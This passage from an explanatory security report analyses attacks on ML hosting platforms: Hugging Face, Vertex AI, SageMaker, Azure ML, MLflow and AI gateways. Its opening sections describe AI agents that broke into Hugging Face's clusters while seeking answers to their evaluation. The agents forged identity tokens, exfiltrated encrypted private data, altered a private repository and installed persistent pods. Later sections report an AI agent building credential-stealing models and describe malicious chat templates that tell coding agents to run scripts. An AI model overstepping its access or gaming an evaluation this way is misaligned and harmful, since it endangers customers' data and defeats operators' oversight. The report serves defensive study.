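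OpenAI describes less extensive access at this step. It confirms that the agents had administrator-level access to one connected cluster, which they used to list its contents, and that they created a privileged pod in another. The companies may be counting differently, since a credential can work on a cluster without its holder doing much there. OpenAI calculates that the agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code in a single pod to having administrator and node-level access across several clusters.

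The agents also found a private signing key among the cluster's secrets. Hugging Face's services used this key to sign identity tokens, short messages that identify who is making a request to another service. A stolen token expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new ones. The issuing service has no record of these forgeries because it didn't create them. Unlike other reports, trackr.live cautions that the forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but other services might have rejected them.

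### What the agents read and changed

The agents were looking for answers to their evaluation, and Hugging Face found that they had opened five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to the evaluation. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the company's statement that the only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches on the dataset server. The first disclosure had left the question of customer data open because the company was still investigating.

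OpenAI's report gives more detail about what happened to the data. The agents downloaded a 16 MB private archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded the parts to a public dataset. They also used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account. Other agents copied small numbers of rows from private datasets. OpenAI doesn't say how these items correspond to the five datasets on Hugging Face's list.

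*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the number five covers only customer content. The agents also downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories and collected credentials for its cloud environments, private network and messaging platform. They read an internal database but didn't write to it, and network records rule out a bulk copy, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

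The agents could also use a stolen GitHub credential to change some internal source code. They modified one private repository, opened a draft request to merge the change and triggered an automated workflow that contacted an outside server. Nobody merged the change, and it never reached production. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's description. OpenAI also says someone deleted the branch, so Hugging Face may have meant that none remained. Both accounts agree with the first disclosure that the published packages and container images were clean.

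The damage was limited partly because of the agents' goals. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's reconstruction, told Fortune that the agents made every destructive cloud request as a dry run, which tests whether an action would succeed without carrying it out. A criminal with the same administrator access to a cluster could have deleted or secretly replaced customers' work.

### Which controls held

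Hugging Face had given the node's role few permissions in its cloud account. Anzenna reports that the cloud provider refused every request to change the account, so the agents could use the role only to learn how the account was laid out. Since a dry run checks the same permissions as a real request, those refusals would also have stopped an intruder who meant to cause damage. Hugging Face's controls also denied 84 operations against stores of credentials and cluster keys, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

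Two other defenses worked. The main Hub database accepted connections only from approved sources, and the agents' two attempts to reach it timed out. A policy on the automated build system prevented altered build scripts from running.

These controls protected particular resources, but the agents could look for another route whenever they met one. The check on web addresses worked as intended, but the agents got around it by trying a local file. The limits on the node's cloud role didn't apply to its identity inside Kubernetes. Each weakness the agents found led them to the next, and the later ones all involved a credential or permission that was broader than its task required.

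Hugging Face's monitoring also detected the attack without prompting a quick response. Its systems combined several weak signals into a coherent warning but gave it too low a priority to alert the staff on call. The first disclosure presented the detection as a success and mentioned improvements to alerting only in its list of repairs. The later reconstruction acknowledged that the company had lost time because of the missed alert. It didn't include the time of the first warning, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

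### Repairs after the intrusion

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in the dataset loader, rebuilt the compromised nodes, and replaced the affected credentials and tokens. It also advised users to replace their own access tokens. According to noze, the company blocked pods' access to the metadata service only after the intrusion.

Anzenna argues that blocking metadata access isn't enough, and that Hugging Face's list of repairs doesn't include adding the missing rule against privileged pods. The second claim appears to be wrong, or at least too strong, because the July 16 disclosure mentions "stricter admission controls on our clusters", the kind of measure that would reject such a pod. But Hugging Face didn't say what the new controls forbid or whether the storage program can still create pods everywhere.

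Replacing the signing key may not stop forged tokens immediately. Services that check tokens often keep a copy of the matching public key, and according to trackr.live, a forged token can continue to work until the service updates its copy or the token expires. Hugging Face hasn't published how long its key replacement took to take full effect.

### Did the 2024 weakness return?

Both attacks at Hugging Face, two years apart, took a node's credentials from the metadata service on Amazon's cloud. This does not necessarily mean that Hugging Face never fixed the problem, or that it undid a fix.

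| | 2024 research | 2026 intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker uploaded | A model | A dataset |
| Where the code first ran | A pod that answers requests with models | A pod that processes datasets |
| Could the pod reach the metadata service? | Yes | Yes |
| How the attacker reached further secrets | Used the node's Kubernetes identity | Used the storage program's permissions to take over nodes |
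| Furthest access in the published accounts | Secrets in one cluster | Administrator access to other clusters |

The two attacks entered through different services, inference pods in 2024 and dataset workers in 2026. It is unclear from the published accounts whether these shared a cluster, or whether the dataset cluster existed in 2024. Hugging Face said at the time of the Wiz research that it ran several clusters across different regions and cloud providers, so it could have fully repaired the inference service and still left the same setting open elsewhere. Alternatively, the 2024 repair may have been incomplete, or a later change to the original cluster may have reopened the setting.

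Hugging Face had known since 2024 that a pod running untrusted content could use the metadata service to act as its node, but at least one production cluster still allowed this in 2026. The dataset workers needed the same protection as the inference service because both processed strangers' files. noze describes the 2026 repair as covering "the whole cluster", so it is unclear whether Hugging Face has also blocked the route in its other clusters.

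## Attacks on managed cloud platforms: Vertex AI and its counterparts

Hugging Face and Replicate ran many customers' work on shared infrastructure, so an attacker who got past one control was soon close to other customers' data. Vertex AI separates customers more strictly, because Google hosts each customer's models in projects reserved for that customer. The published attacks on Vertex AI have mostly exposed other models and files belonging to the same company. The damage could still be severe, since deploying one malicious model could expose every model the company had in service.

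### The customer's project and Google's tenant projects

A customer's own project holds the storage buckets, Model Registry and tables in BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large datasets. The computing takes place in tenant projects. *ModeLeak*, published in November 2024 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, follows a model through three tenant projects. One is dedicated to the customer's project and handles tuning, another runs the customer's training code, and a third serves the finished model.

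Code in a tenant project uses service agents to read training data from the customer's project and write results back. According to Google Cloud, a training job or deployed model acts with the permissions of its own identity, not those of the person who created it. Four identities matter in the attacks:

| Identity | What uses it by default | Main access |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex AI service agent | The platform itself, for example to fetch an uploaded model | Reads and changes the customer's files and BigQuery tables |
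| Custom Code Service Agent | Training code that the customer supplies | Reads and changes the customer's files and BigQuery tables |
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent | AI agents that the customer deploys | Reads every storage bucket in the customer's project |
| Prediction account (custom-online-prediction) | The container that answers requests with a model | Reads model files in the tenant project |

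A service agent's credentials give access to the customer's data even when the code that stole them runs in a project Google owns. The prediction account belongs to the tenant project, so it mainly gives access to what Google keeps there.

### From one permission to a project's data

The first of the two attacks in ModeLeak requires only an account in the customer's project with permission to create custom jobs, which run training code in a container image that the user chooses. Unit 42 supplied an image that opened a remote command line and found that the job was running as the Custom Code Service Agent. The researchers obtained the agent's credentials from the metadata service, which let them list the project's service accounts, read and change every storage bucket, and access every BigQuery table.

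The researchers also obtained the script that Google used to set up the machine. It mentioned Google's internal image repositories, and they downloaded images that their original account couldn't access. They couldn't determine how much this exposed, because Google sets permissions on each repository as a whole.

Google fixed both ModeLeak flaws, according to Unit 42, but neither Unit 42's article nor the report in SC Media describes the repair. Google's documentation suggests that the repair for the first attack was narrow. In July 2026, Google still listed permissions for the Custom Code Service Agent to create and delete buckets, change the files in them, and read and update BigQuery tables. It also warned that permission to create custom jobs "effectively grants editor-level access" to those services. This is the escalation that Unit 42 reported, which Google now documents as a property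 of the platform. Google may have closed the route to its internal repositories or fixed something else that it hasn't described.

The broad default is practical because training code has to read data and save results, and Google can't know in advance which buckets a job will need. A narrow default would make many ordinary jobs fail. But an administrator who lets a data scientist start training jobs may not expect this to give access to every file in the project, and would have to read a long page of permissions to find out.

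The default is harder to defend on Ray, an open-source system that spreads machine learning work across many computers. In *Double Agent*, published through the security company XM Cyber, Shparaga and Hasson (2026) examined the version of Ray that Google runs inside Vertex AI. Google attaches the Custom Code Service Agent to the cluster's head node, the machine that coordinates the others. They found that a user with the read-only "Viewer" role could open a link in Google's web console and get a root command line on that machine. The user could then take the agent's token from the metadata service and use it to read and change storage buckets and BigQuery data.

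The token didn't carry all of the agent's permissions. The agent's role lets it obtain credentials for other service accounts, but Google had limited the token's scope, a separate list of the services a token can be used for, which blocked such requests. Google told Shparaga and Hasson that the service was "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team. An administrator who assigns a role called Viewer reasonably expects that its holder can't change anything, so this looks more like an insecure default than a customer's mistake.

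### An altered container image

The custom job and Ray attacks require someone inside the company to misuse their access. ModeLeak's second attack requires only that an employee deploy a malicious model by mistake. In Unit 42's scenario, a data scientist finds the model in a public repository, imports it into Vertex AI and deploys it.

To build such a model, the researchers trained a harmless one on Vertex AI and exported it. The exported folder contained the weights and a configuration file that named the container image to run them in. The researchers replaced that image with their own, which opened a remote command line when it started, and imported the model again. The attack did not depend on the weights, so converting them to safetensors or scanning them for dangerous pickle instructions would not have stopped it.

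After deployment, the code ran in the tenant project under the prediction account. The project held three Kubernetes clusters, and the account could request credentials for them because Google had linked cloud permissions to Kubernetes identities. The code couldn't create, change or delete anything in the clusters, or run commands in other containers, but it had broad read access. The researchers used the credentials to list pods in more than one cluster. The pod descriptions included the addresses of the images they ran, and some of those images belonged to models that other teams had deployed from the same customer project. The account's token was enough to download these images.

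The storage buckets contained the files of every model that the customer had deployed to an endpoint, and the researchers matched identifiers in the folder names to entries in the customer's Model Registry. The buckets also held adapters, the extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a large language model. Adapters can reflect a company's private training data. A malicious model could copy these files, even though Google's console doesn't let the customer export a tuned language model.

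Unit 42's term for this, "model-to-model infection", is an overstatement. The prediction account could read other models but not alter them, so the malicious model could not spread its code to them. The attack ends with the theft of models, and Unit 42 carried it out only against models in its own test project.

### Replacing a model during upload

The ModeLeak scenario relies on an employee choosing a malicious model. Hadad, also writing for Unit 42, found an attack that works even when a company deploys only models it trained itself. In *Pickle in the Middle* (June 2026), the attacker receives the company's model during upload and gives Google a different one.

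The attack depends on the rule that no two Google Cloud storage buckets can have the same name. Anyone who can predict a bucket's name can therefore create it first, which security researchers call *bucket squatting*. If a customer hadn't chosen a bucket, Vertex AI's Python library built a name from the customer's project ID and the region of the data centre. If a bucket with that name already existed, the library uploaded the model to it, even if someone else owned it.

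An attacker could create the bucket in their own project and open it to anyone with a Google Cloud identity. This let the customer's library write to the bucket and Google's service agent read from it, so neither received an error. From this point on, the attacker had a copy of the customer's model, which is already a theft. To run code as well, the attacker had to replace the file before the service agent fetched it. Hadad set up a small program that Google Cloud started automatically whenever a file arrived. In the test, the events took place in this order:

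| Time after upload | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The customer's library uploads the model to the attacker's bucket |
| 0.80 seconds | The attacker's program detects the file |
| 1.43 seconds | The program replaces it with a malicious model |
| 2.46 seconds | Google's service agent reads the malicious model |

The attacker won by about one second. A person watching the bucket would have been too slow, but an automated program was fast enough. The test file was only 601 bytes, so the timing might differ for a larger model.

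The malicious code ran only when the customer deployed the model and the serving container opened the file with joblib. This could happen long after the service agent read the file. The code took the prediction account's token from the metadata service, collected the container's environment variables and sent both to an outside address. The customer had followed the standard instructions and saw no sign that the file had changed.

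#### Who was exposed

The attack required that the customer's default bucket not already exist in the region and that the customer leave the bucket setting empty. The first condition usually held for a project that had not yet used Vertex AI in that region. If the library had already created the bucket, the company owned it and was safe there, because the attacker could not take the name. The attacker therefore had to act before the first upload, and would probably get the best results by creating buckets for many projects in advance and waiting.

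The attacker needed only a Google Cloud project and the ID of the victim's project, which outsiders can often find. They didn't need a password or any access to the victim's project, and they didn't have to deceive an employee. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of anyone using the technique outside its own tests.

#### The affected versions and two repairs

Hadad confirmed the flaw in versions 1.139.0 and 1.140.0, the newest at the time of testing. Other versions were probably affected too, because Google didn't change the naming code until 1.144.0. That release, on March 31, 2026, added a random value to the bucket's name so that an attacker could no longer predict it. Version 1.148.0, released on April 15, added the missing ownership check. The check protects customers even if an attacker learns or guesses the name, so Unit 42 recommends 1.148.0 or later.

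Google received the report on March 5 and gave it the top severity rating within five days. But the faulty code was in a library on customers' machines, so Google couldn't fix it for them. The Hacker News advises customers to check the version wherever the library runs, including notebooks, automated build jobs and training pipelines. A company could easily update its production servers but miss a data scientist's notebook, where many uploads begin.

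Google had recently repaired a very similar flaw. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe CVE-2026-2473, a bucket-squatting vulnerability in Vertex AI Experiments, the part of the platform that records training runs. It affected versions from 1.21.0 up to but not including 1.133.0 and could also let an outsider steal models or run code. Google published the bulletin on February 20, 2026, less than two weeks before Hadad reported the same kind of error in the code for uploading models. The repair in 1.133.0 evidently didn't cover every place where the library used a predictable bucket name.

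Hadad used a language model to search the library's code for names that the library derives from project details, which was much faster than analyzing the code by hand. Google could have run the same search after the first flaw, and so could an attacker. Google's bulletins have no entry for Pickle in the Middle or ModeLeak. A customer who relied on them would have learned of the flaw in Experiments but not the one in model uploads.

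#### What the stolen token could read

The token had the broadest scope that Google Cloud offers, so only the prediction account's permissions limited it. Hadad found that it gave access to three kinds of information beyond the model it was meant to serve:

- files from other deployments in the same tenant project, including a complete model with its trained weights
- the names of all the BigQuery datasets and tables in the victim's own project, with lists of who could access the datasets
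- logs from the tenant project, which named its clusters, its active deployments and the addresses of Google's internal container images

Hadad doesn't report reading the contents of any BigQuery table. The names and access lists would still help an attacker plan a next step, because the names suggest which tables are valuable and the lists show which identities can open them.

### How far the attack was "cross-tenant"

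The title of Hadad's article describes the result as "Cross-Tenant RCE", where RCE stands for remote code execution. The term is accurate for the start of the attack, in which the attacker uses an unrelated Google Cloud project, perhaps in another company, to run code in a container that serves the victim's model.

The other models the code could read next were in the same tenant project, and Google dedicates each tenant project to one customer's project, so the term doesn't describe this part of the attack. Hadad calls this part "cross-deployment" theft, which is more exact. Neither Hadad nor Unit 42 (2024) reports opening a model that belonged to a different customer. To steal models from ten companies, an attacker would have had to intercept an upload from each of them.

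At Hugging Face, by contrast, a single malicious model in 2024 reached secrets in a cluster that served many customers. Vertex AI keeps customers in separate projects, which seems to have prevented this, even though its prediction account had more access than it needed. The protection is weaker when a software company serves models for its own clients from a single Google Cloud project. Google treats the company as one customer, so a malicious model could expose all of the clients' models.

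### What the 2024 repair changed

The token in Pickle in the Middle belongs to the same account that Unit 42 used in ModeLeak about sixteen months earlier. Google announced fixes between the two, so comparing the attacks gives some idea of what the fixes changed.

| | ModeLeak, 2024 | Pickle in the Middle, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How the code arrived | In an altered container image | In a replaced joblib file |
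| Other deployments' model files | Read | Read |
| Adapters for language models | Read | Not reported |
| Container images | Downloaded | Addresses read in logs |
| Kubernetes clusters | Obtained credentials and listed pods | Names read in logs |
| BigQuery in the customer's project | Not reported | Read names and access lists |

The most damaging ability remained, as code in one deployment could read model files from the others in both years. Google may have removed the account's access to clusters and images, since Hadad reports seeing only their names and addresses. But Hadad doesn't mention trying to obtain cluster credentials or download images, so the difference could also come from what each researcher tried. Google may also have restricted access to model files in 2024, only for a later change to restore it.

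In both attacks, the prediction account could do more than the one task that Google Cloud documents for it. The two fixes in 2026 changed how the Python library chooses a bucket but left the account's permissions unchanged. Google may have narrowed those permissions separately, but it hasn't said so. Customers who don't want to depend on Google having done this can run the container under their own service account.

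The 2026 fixes blocked one way of delivering a malicious model to Vertex AI. If the account's permissions are unchanged, a malicious model delivered another way can still read other models' files.

### Models whose names change owners

One such route is through cloud providers' model catalogues. Vertex AI's Model Garden lists models from Hugging Face, and a customer can deploy one in a few steps without handling the files. Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, has a similar catalogue. Both catalogues refer to a Hugging Face model by its author's name followed by the model's name.

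Unit 42 found that someone else can take over these names, a problem it calls Model Namespace Reuse. If an author deletes their Hugging Face account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a model under the old title. A program that downloads the model by name then gets the new owner's files.

Deletion at least gives users a warning, since their programs stop working until someone takes the name. But when an author transfers a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the programs keep working. If the author later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirection ends and requests go to the attacker's model, with no interruption to warn users.

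Unit 42 searched Vertex AI's catalogue for models whose author accounts no longer existed and found several that Google still marked as verified. The researchers registered one of the account names, uploaded a model that opened a remote command line, and deployed it through Vertex AI, where their code ran in the endpoint's container. They did the same on Azure AI Foundry and received the endpoint's permissions, which gave them an initial foothold in the user's Azure environment.

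The researchers stopped at that point on both platforms. On Vertex AI, they describe a dedicated container with limited access and don't report reading other models from it. The published work therefore demonstrates initial access but not a complete attack chain. It still makes ModeLeak's scenario more plausible, because a careful employee might refuse an unknown model from a public repository but trust one verified in Google's catalogue.

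Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans the catalogue every day for models whose author accounts no longer exist, and customers can't deploy the ones it finds. This should catch most abandoned names, but it may miss one that an attacker registers between two scans, because the account will exist again by the next scan. Unit 42 also discussed the problem with Microsoft and Hugging Face. It doesn't describe a change by either company, and it says the risk remains.

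Outside the two catalogues, the researchers found thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. They also found reusable names in the catalogue of Kaggle, Google's site for data science. Developers can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model, using the identifier that Hugging Face assigns to each change. An attacker who takes over the name can't reproduce that identifier with different files, so the request fails instead of returning the malicious model. Copying the model to storage that the company controls also works if somebody has checked the copy.

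### Default permissions of AI agents on Vertex AI

Vertex AI also hosts AI agents, programs in which a language model decides which tools to use. A tool is ordinary Python code, such as a function that converts currencies. When developers deployed an agent with Google's development kit, the kit packed the agent's code into a pickle file, and the platform ran the code in a tenant project. A malicious agent therefore works much like a malicious model, except that its harmful code can be placed in a tool and run only when someone asks the agent a question.

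In Unit 42's *Double Agents* (2026), researchers deployed an agent with a tool that requested credentials from the metadata service. They received the credentials of the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, whose default permissions let them read every file in every storage bucket of the customer's project. An agent had this access even if it needed only one folder of documents or no files at all.

The researchers also used the credentials to download some of Google's private container images, which form the core of the agent service, and to list others they hadn't known about. In the tenant project they found the agent's own deployment files, which named more internal buckets, but Google blocked their attempt to open one. If they could have changed Google's images, they could have put code into every customer's agents. Google told Unit 42 that firm controls prevent the service agent from altering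 production images. The exposure therefore gave attackers information about Google's software but no way to reach other customers.

The token's scope was very broad and included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the service agent also needs permission to open a particular mailbox or document, and by default it has none. By contrast, Ray's token had wide permissions and a scope that blocked some of them. In both cases one check, either scope or permissions, limited the access that the other would have allowed. This protection fails if an administrator grants the missing permission for an unrelated reason. Customers couldn't edit the scopes themselves.

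An attacker inside the company could use the same weakness without deploying a new agent. Shparaga and Hasson added malicious code to a tool in an existing agent. They needed permission to update the agent but no storage permissions, because the platform accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account. The service agent's credentials then let them read the agent's chat sessions and stored memories as well as the customer's files. They call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged program to act for them.

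Google told Shparaga and Hasson that this, too, was working as intended. After hearing from Unit 42, it revised its documentation to explain which accounts Vertex AI uses, and recommended that customers replace the default service agent with an account of their own. Google has also changed the kit's deployment process, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. None of these steps clearly reduces the default permissions, so customers who accept the standard settings may still give an agent read access to all of their stored files.

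### Default roles on Amazon SageMaker

There is less research on the other large platforms. Aqua Security's *Shadow Roles* is the closest counterpart to the Vertex AI work. It describes an attack that starts with a malicious Hugging Face model in one Amazon service and ends in another.

SageMaker's quick setup automatically created an execution role. Aqua Security found that a policy on this role let it read and write files in every S3 bucket in the customer's account, not just those with "sagemaker" in their names. A Hugging Face model can include a Python file with functions for loading the model and making predictions, which SageMaker calls when it serves the model. The researchers put their code in this file, and it ran even if the user had turned off `trust_remote_code`, because that setting controls Hugging Face's transformers library and doesn't affect SageMaker's own server.

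The code then looked for buckets belonging to AWS Glue, a service that prepares data for analysis. Glue keeps its job scripts in buckets with a recognisable name. The malicious model added code to those scripts to steal each job's credentials the next time it ran. AWS's logs recorded its writes to every such bucket in the account.

This attack chain works because one service could write to files that another service would later run. The attacker doesn't need to steal a credential at the start, since the model's code already has access to the execution role, or to find a flaw in Glue, which runs whatever script is in its bucket. Write access on SageMaker let a malicious model move from one service into the next, whereas the prediction account on Vertex AI could only read, so a malicious model there could copy neighbouring models but not take them over.

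Aqua Security explains how an attacker might go on to take control of the whole account. CloudFormation, which creates cloud resources from template files, also keeps its templates in S3. An attacker could add an administrator role to a template, and AWS would create the role when someone deployed the template, provided that person was allowed to create such roles. Aqua presents this as a possible scenario, and it is less certain than the changes the researchers made to Glue's scripts.

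AWS responded by limiting SageMaker's default role to the buckets that the setup process creates, and it made similar changes to Glue and to EMR, another data-processing service. It emailed affected customers that they needed to narrow their existing roles themselves, so roles created before the change may still have the old permissions. AWS said that the services were "operating as expected", but also that the new policies had resolved the issue. Aqua found that Ray's open-source code for AWS created the same kind of role, with full access to S3. Ray's developers had not replied by the time Aqua published its findings.

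Other work on SageMaker concerns attackers who are already inside the account. Palo Alto Networks' *Securing Amazon SageMaker* warns that the default roles can access Glue and Lambda, and lists ways to move between SageMaker domains, the separate environments a company sets up for its teams. Grzelak, in *Privilege escalation with SageMaker and there's more hiding in execution roles*, compares privilege escalation in SageMaker to an older problem with Amazon's virtual machines, in which someone allowed to restart a machine and edit its settings can change the code it runs and so gain the permissions of the machine's role.

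### Storage accounts in Azure Machine Learning

The attack on Azure Machine Learning, Microsoft's platform for training and deploying models, also requires the attacker to have some access already. The platform creates a Python script for each step of a customer's pipeline and keeps it in a linked storage account. Orca Security found that someone who could change these scripts could run code with the identity of the machine that executed them. The weakness in Glue was similar, since write access to a file also let an attacker act with the identity of whatever ran it.

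Infosecurity Magazine's *Privilege Escalation Flaw Found in Azure Machine Learning Service* reports that, under default settings, an attacker could use the flaw to compromise a whole subscription, the unit in which Azure groups and bills a customer's resources. Orca stresses that the result depends on the identity assigned to the machine. Both can be true if the default identity has broad permissions, but a customer who assigned an identity with narrower permissions would face much less danger.

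NetSPI's *Hijacking Azure Machine Learning Notebooks (via Storage Accounts)* applies the same idea to notebooks, the documents in which data scientists write and run code. An attacker with excessive permissions on the storage account can run code in the notebooks. NetSPI also describes a flaw, now fixed, that let users with the Reader role do the same, much as Ray on Vertex AI gave Viewers a root command line.

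None of these Azure Machine Learning attacks begins with a malicious model. A model could in principle start one if it ran under an identity that could write to the linked storage account. It could then insert the attacker's code into the scripts stored there, which the customer's pipelines would run. Unit 42's test on Azure AI Foundry shows that a model from a catalogue can run code on a Microsoft endpoint, but the test went no further. The lack of a published attack combining these steps is only weak evidence that Azure is safer, because researchers have examined Vertex AI's serving containers far more closely.

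## Chains compared with single-stage compromises

A malicious model can run without giving the attacker a useful credential, and an attacker can steal a cloud credential without using a model. Both happened in 2026. An attack chain like the one Wiz demonstrated at Hugging Face combines a malicious model with credential theft, which changes how far the attacker gets and how hard they are to remove.

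### Entry, reach, persistence and visibility

| | Code runs but finds no useful cloud permissions | Cloud access without model code | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker needs first | Someone to load the file | A flaw in an exposed service, or a leaked key | Someone to load the file where it can get a useful credential |
| Reach | The model, the requests it answers and anything stored in the container | Whatever the stolen identity may use | The container, the identity's permissions and any further credentials they expose |
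| How long access lasts | Until someone takes the file out of service | Until the credential expires or its owner cancels it | Possibly after the file and the first credential are both gone |
| Where defenders could notice it | The file itself, or the container's activity | Cloud logs that show an unfamiliar address | The same places, but requests can come from the expected machine |

Restarting a pod erases whatever the attacker wrote inside it, but the platform then reloads the malicious model and runs its code again. A temporary cloud credential usually expires within hours, so a thief who can't return to the source loses access, whereas code inside a pod can request a new credential. If the credential is powerful enough, the attacker can also set up access that doesn't depend on the model, as the agents did at Hugging Face in July 2026 when they installed self-restarting pods.

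A thief who uses a stolen credential on their own computer leaves that computer's address in the cloud provider's logs. A malicious model can send the same requests from the pod, so the logs show the identity and address that administrators expect. But a chain takes more steps than a simple theft, and each step is another chance for someone to notice the attack.

### Malicious uploads in November 2026

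On November 26, 2026, a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious ones, or about one in 650,000. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) traces them to two campaigns. All five used GGUF, a common format for running language models on one's own computer. A GGUF file contains a chat template, which can add text to the conversation that is hidden from the user.

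In the larger campaign, Mir2k, the template included an instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. That command would start a program hidden after the weights in the same file, a remote access trojan that lets an attacker control the computer. In the other campaign, a trigger phrase made the template insert a fake instruction for a coding agent to download and run a script.

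With either kind of file, a person or an agent still had to run the command, because loading the file did not run the attacker's code. An inference service that loaded a Mir2k model would only have passed the text on to whoever queried it. The trojan also needed Windows, which few model servers use.

The five repositories had 2,428 downloads in total. Düzgün counts these as victims in the title but acknowledges in the article that fewer people may have been affected. Mir2k's attacker did not add the instruction to the templates until November 26, so anyone who downloaded a model earlier received the hidden trojan without the prompt to start it. The scan may have missed other malware, since Düzgün's tool looks for altered templates and hidden data in GGUF files.

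Two days before that scan, the security company JFrog found models that were much closer to starting an attack chain. According to ThreatRoundup, an AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had built and uploaded them. Their code collected the container's environment variables and any Kubernetes token, then saved them in the attacker's Hugging Face repository. Model servers often need to contact Hugging Face, so this traffic could look normal.

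Fourteen seconds after its upload, the first model ran on the machine that had made it and published the agent's own OpenAI key and database password. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. This model searched for model folders and for the settings of several database and messaging programs, apparently because the attacker was targeting a particular model-serving platform. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had sent back data from a real victim.

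Any of these models would have started a chain if a platform had loaded it in a pod whose token could read other tenants' secrets or create new pods, or whose environment contained a password for a shared database. In a pod with Kubernetes' minimal default account and no stored secrets, the same code would have collected little more than a description of the hardware. The uploader can't choose the outcome, because it depends on permissions the operator set beforehand.

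### Cloud credentials stolen through MLflow

MLflow is an open-source program that teams use to track experiments and to store and deploy models. It can send webhooks, which are automatic messages to a web address when something happens, such as a new model arriving. The default server let anyone who could connect to it create and test a webhook, and the test showed them the reply from that address.

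OSV's *CVE-2026-64849* (2026) explains that MLflow blocked internal addresses entered by users, but followed redirects without checking where they led. An attacker could therefore enter a harmless address that redirected to the metadata service, and read the machine's cloud credentials in the reply. MLflow's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.15.0.

The flaw became public in August 2026. SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* quotes the security company WatchTowr as saying that attackers began using it within hours after it received a catalogue number. They took credentials from cloud metadata services. The US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to install the fix. People download MLflow more than 60 million times a month, but that figure doesn't measure how many vulnerable servers were open to the internet.

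These attackers didn't need anyone to load a file. They could only make the server fetch an address, so Amazon's session tokens should have stopped most attempts. An operator who turned on the tokens after the MLflow attacks would have closed this route, but a malicious model can run code, so it could still request a token itself unless the hop limit kept the token from reaching its pod.

How much the thieves gained depended on what the server's role allowed. A role that could only read the server's own experiment files would have limited the damage to those files. If the role could also start machines or change container images, the thieves could have used the stolen credential to begin a longer attack chain.

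### Attacks on AI gateways

An AI gateway is a program that sits between a company's applications and the language models they use. It typically stores keys for several model providers, so breaking into one gateway can expose all those keys. Microsoft (2026) described attacks on LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, and on two other AI programs, and none of these attacks began with a model file.

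In the LiteLLM case, attackers ran commands through the gateway and read its environment variables, including the address and password of its Azure database. They used these to copy records that could contain the providers' keys and the keys the gateway had issued to its users. They also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and added a login key so they could return. Each step gave them what they needed for the next, so this was an attack chain, although it involved neither a model nor a cloud role.

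The second program was RAGFlow, which answers questions using a company's documents. The attackers altered its startup code to send them every provider key added afterwards, and this change could survive a restart if the altered files remained in place. They didn't install a miner. Microsoft is confident that they came in through the exposed application but couldn't determine which flaw let them run code.

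Kestra, the third, runs automated workflows. Microsoft believes the attackers got past the login and submitted their own workflow, which Kestra ran like any other. The container had access to Docker, which manages all the containers on the machine, so the attackers could read the other containers' environment variables without breaking into them.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes how Wiz got past the login of the LiteLLM gateway and then used a feature that lets administrators write their own filtering code. The code ran as root, so Wiz could use it to steal cloud credentials. Wiz also ran decoy servers for 90 days and recorded sustained attacks on LiteLLM and other AI services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026).

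Some attackers stop at this stage. KBI.Media's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* describes one who guessed the login to an Amazon cloud environment and installed a cryptocurrency miner. The environment hosted a LiteLLM gateway, which a more ambitious attacker could have used to reach the connected AI and cloud systems.

### How severity scores treat a chain

Security teams often use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, to decide what to repair first. The base score combines how easily an attacker can use a flaw with how much harm it does. FIRST, the non-profit that owns CVSS, tells analysts to count only outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve.

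FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that if, for example, a web server reveals the administrator's password to anyone who asks, the analyst should count only a loss of confidentiality, because there may be nowhere for the attacker to log in. This rule is reasonable for a single flaw, since an analyst can't know what a password opens on every customer's system, but a chain depends on what the password opens.

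For the MLflow flaw, OSV lists a high loss of confidentiality, a low loss of integrity and no loss of availability. If the stolen credential allowed its holder to delete a company's data, the rating would not include that harm. The flaw still scored 9.3, high enough for most teams to treat it as urgent, so the omission mattered little. It could matter more if a flaw with a middling score exposed an equally powerful credential.

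When one flaw gives an attacker what they need to use another, FIRST allows analysts to combine the scores. They take the easier conditions of entry and the greater harm:

| Flaw | Who can use it | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | Someone with an ordinary account on the machine | High |
| B | Anyone on the network, if a user takes part | Low |
| B followed by A | Anyone on the network, if a user takes part | High |

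Flaw B lets an outsider run code as a local user, which is the access flaw A requires. Considered separately, flaw A seems hard to reach and flaw B seems minor. FIRST's guidance, which is not a formal part of the scoring system, asks analysts to publish the separate scores next to the combined one.

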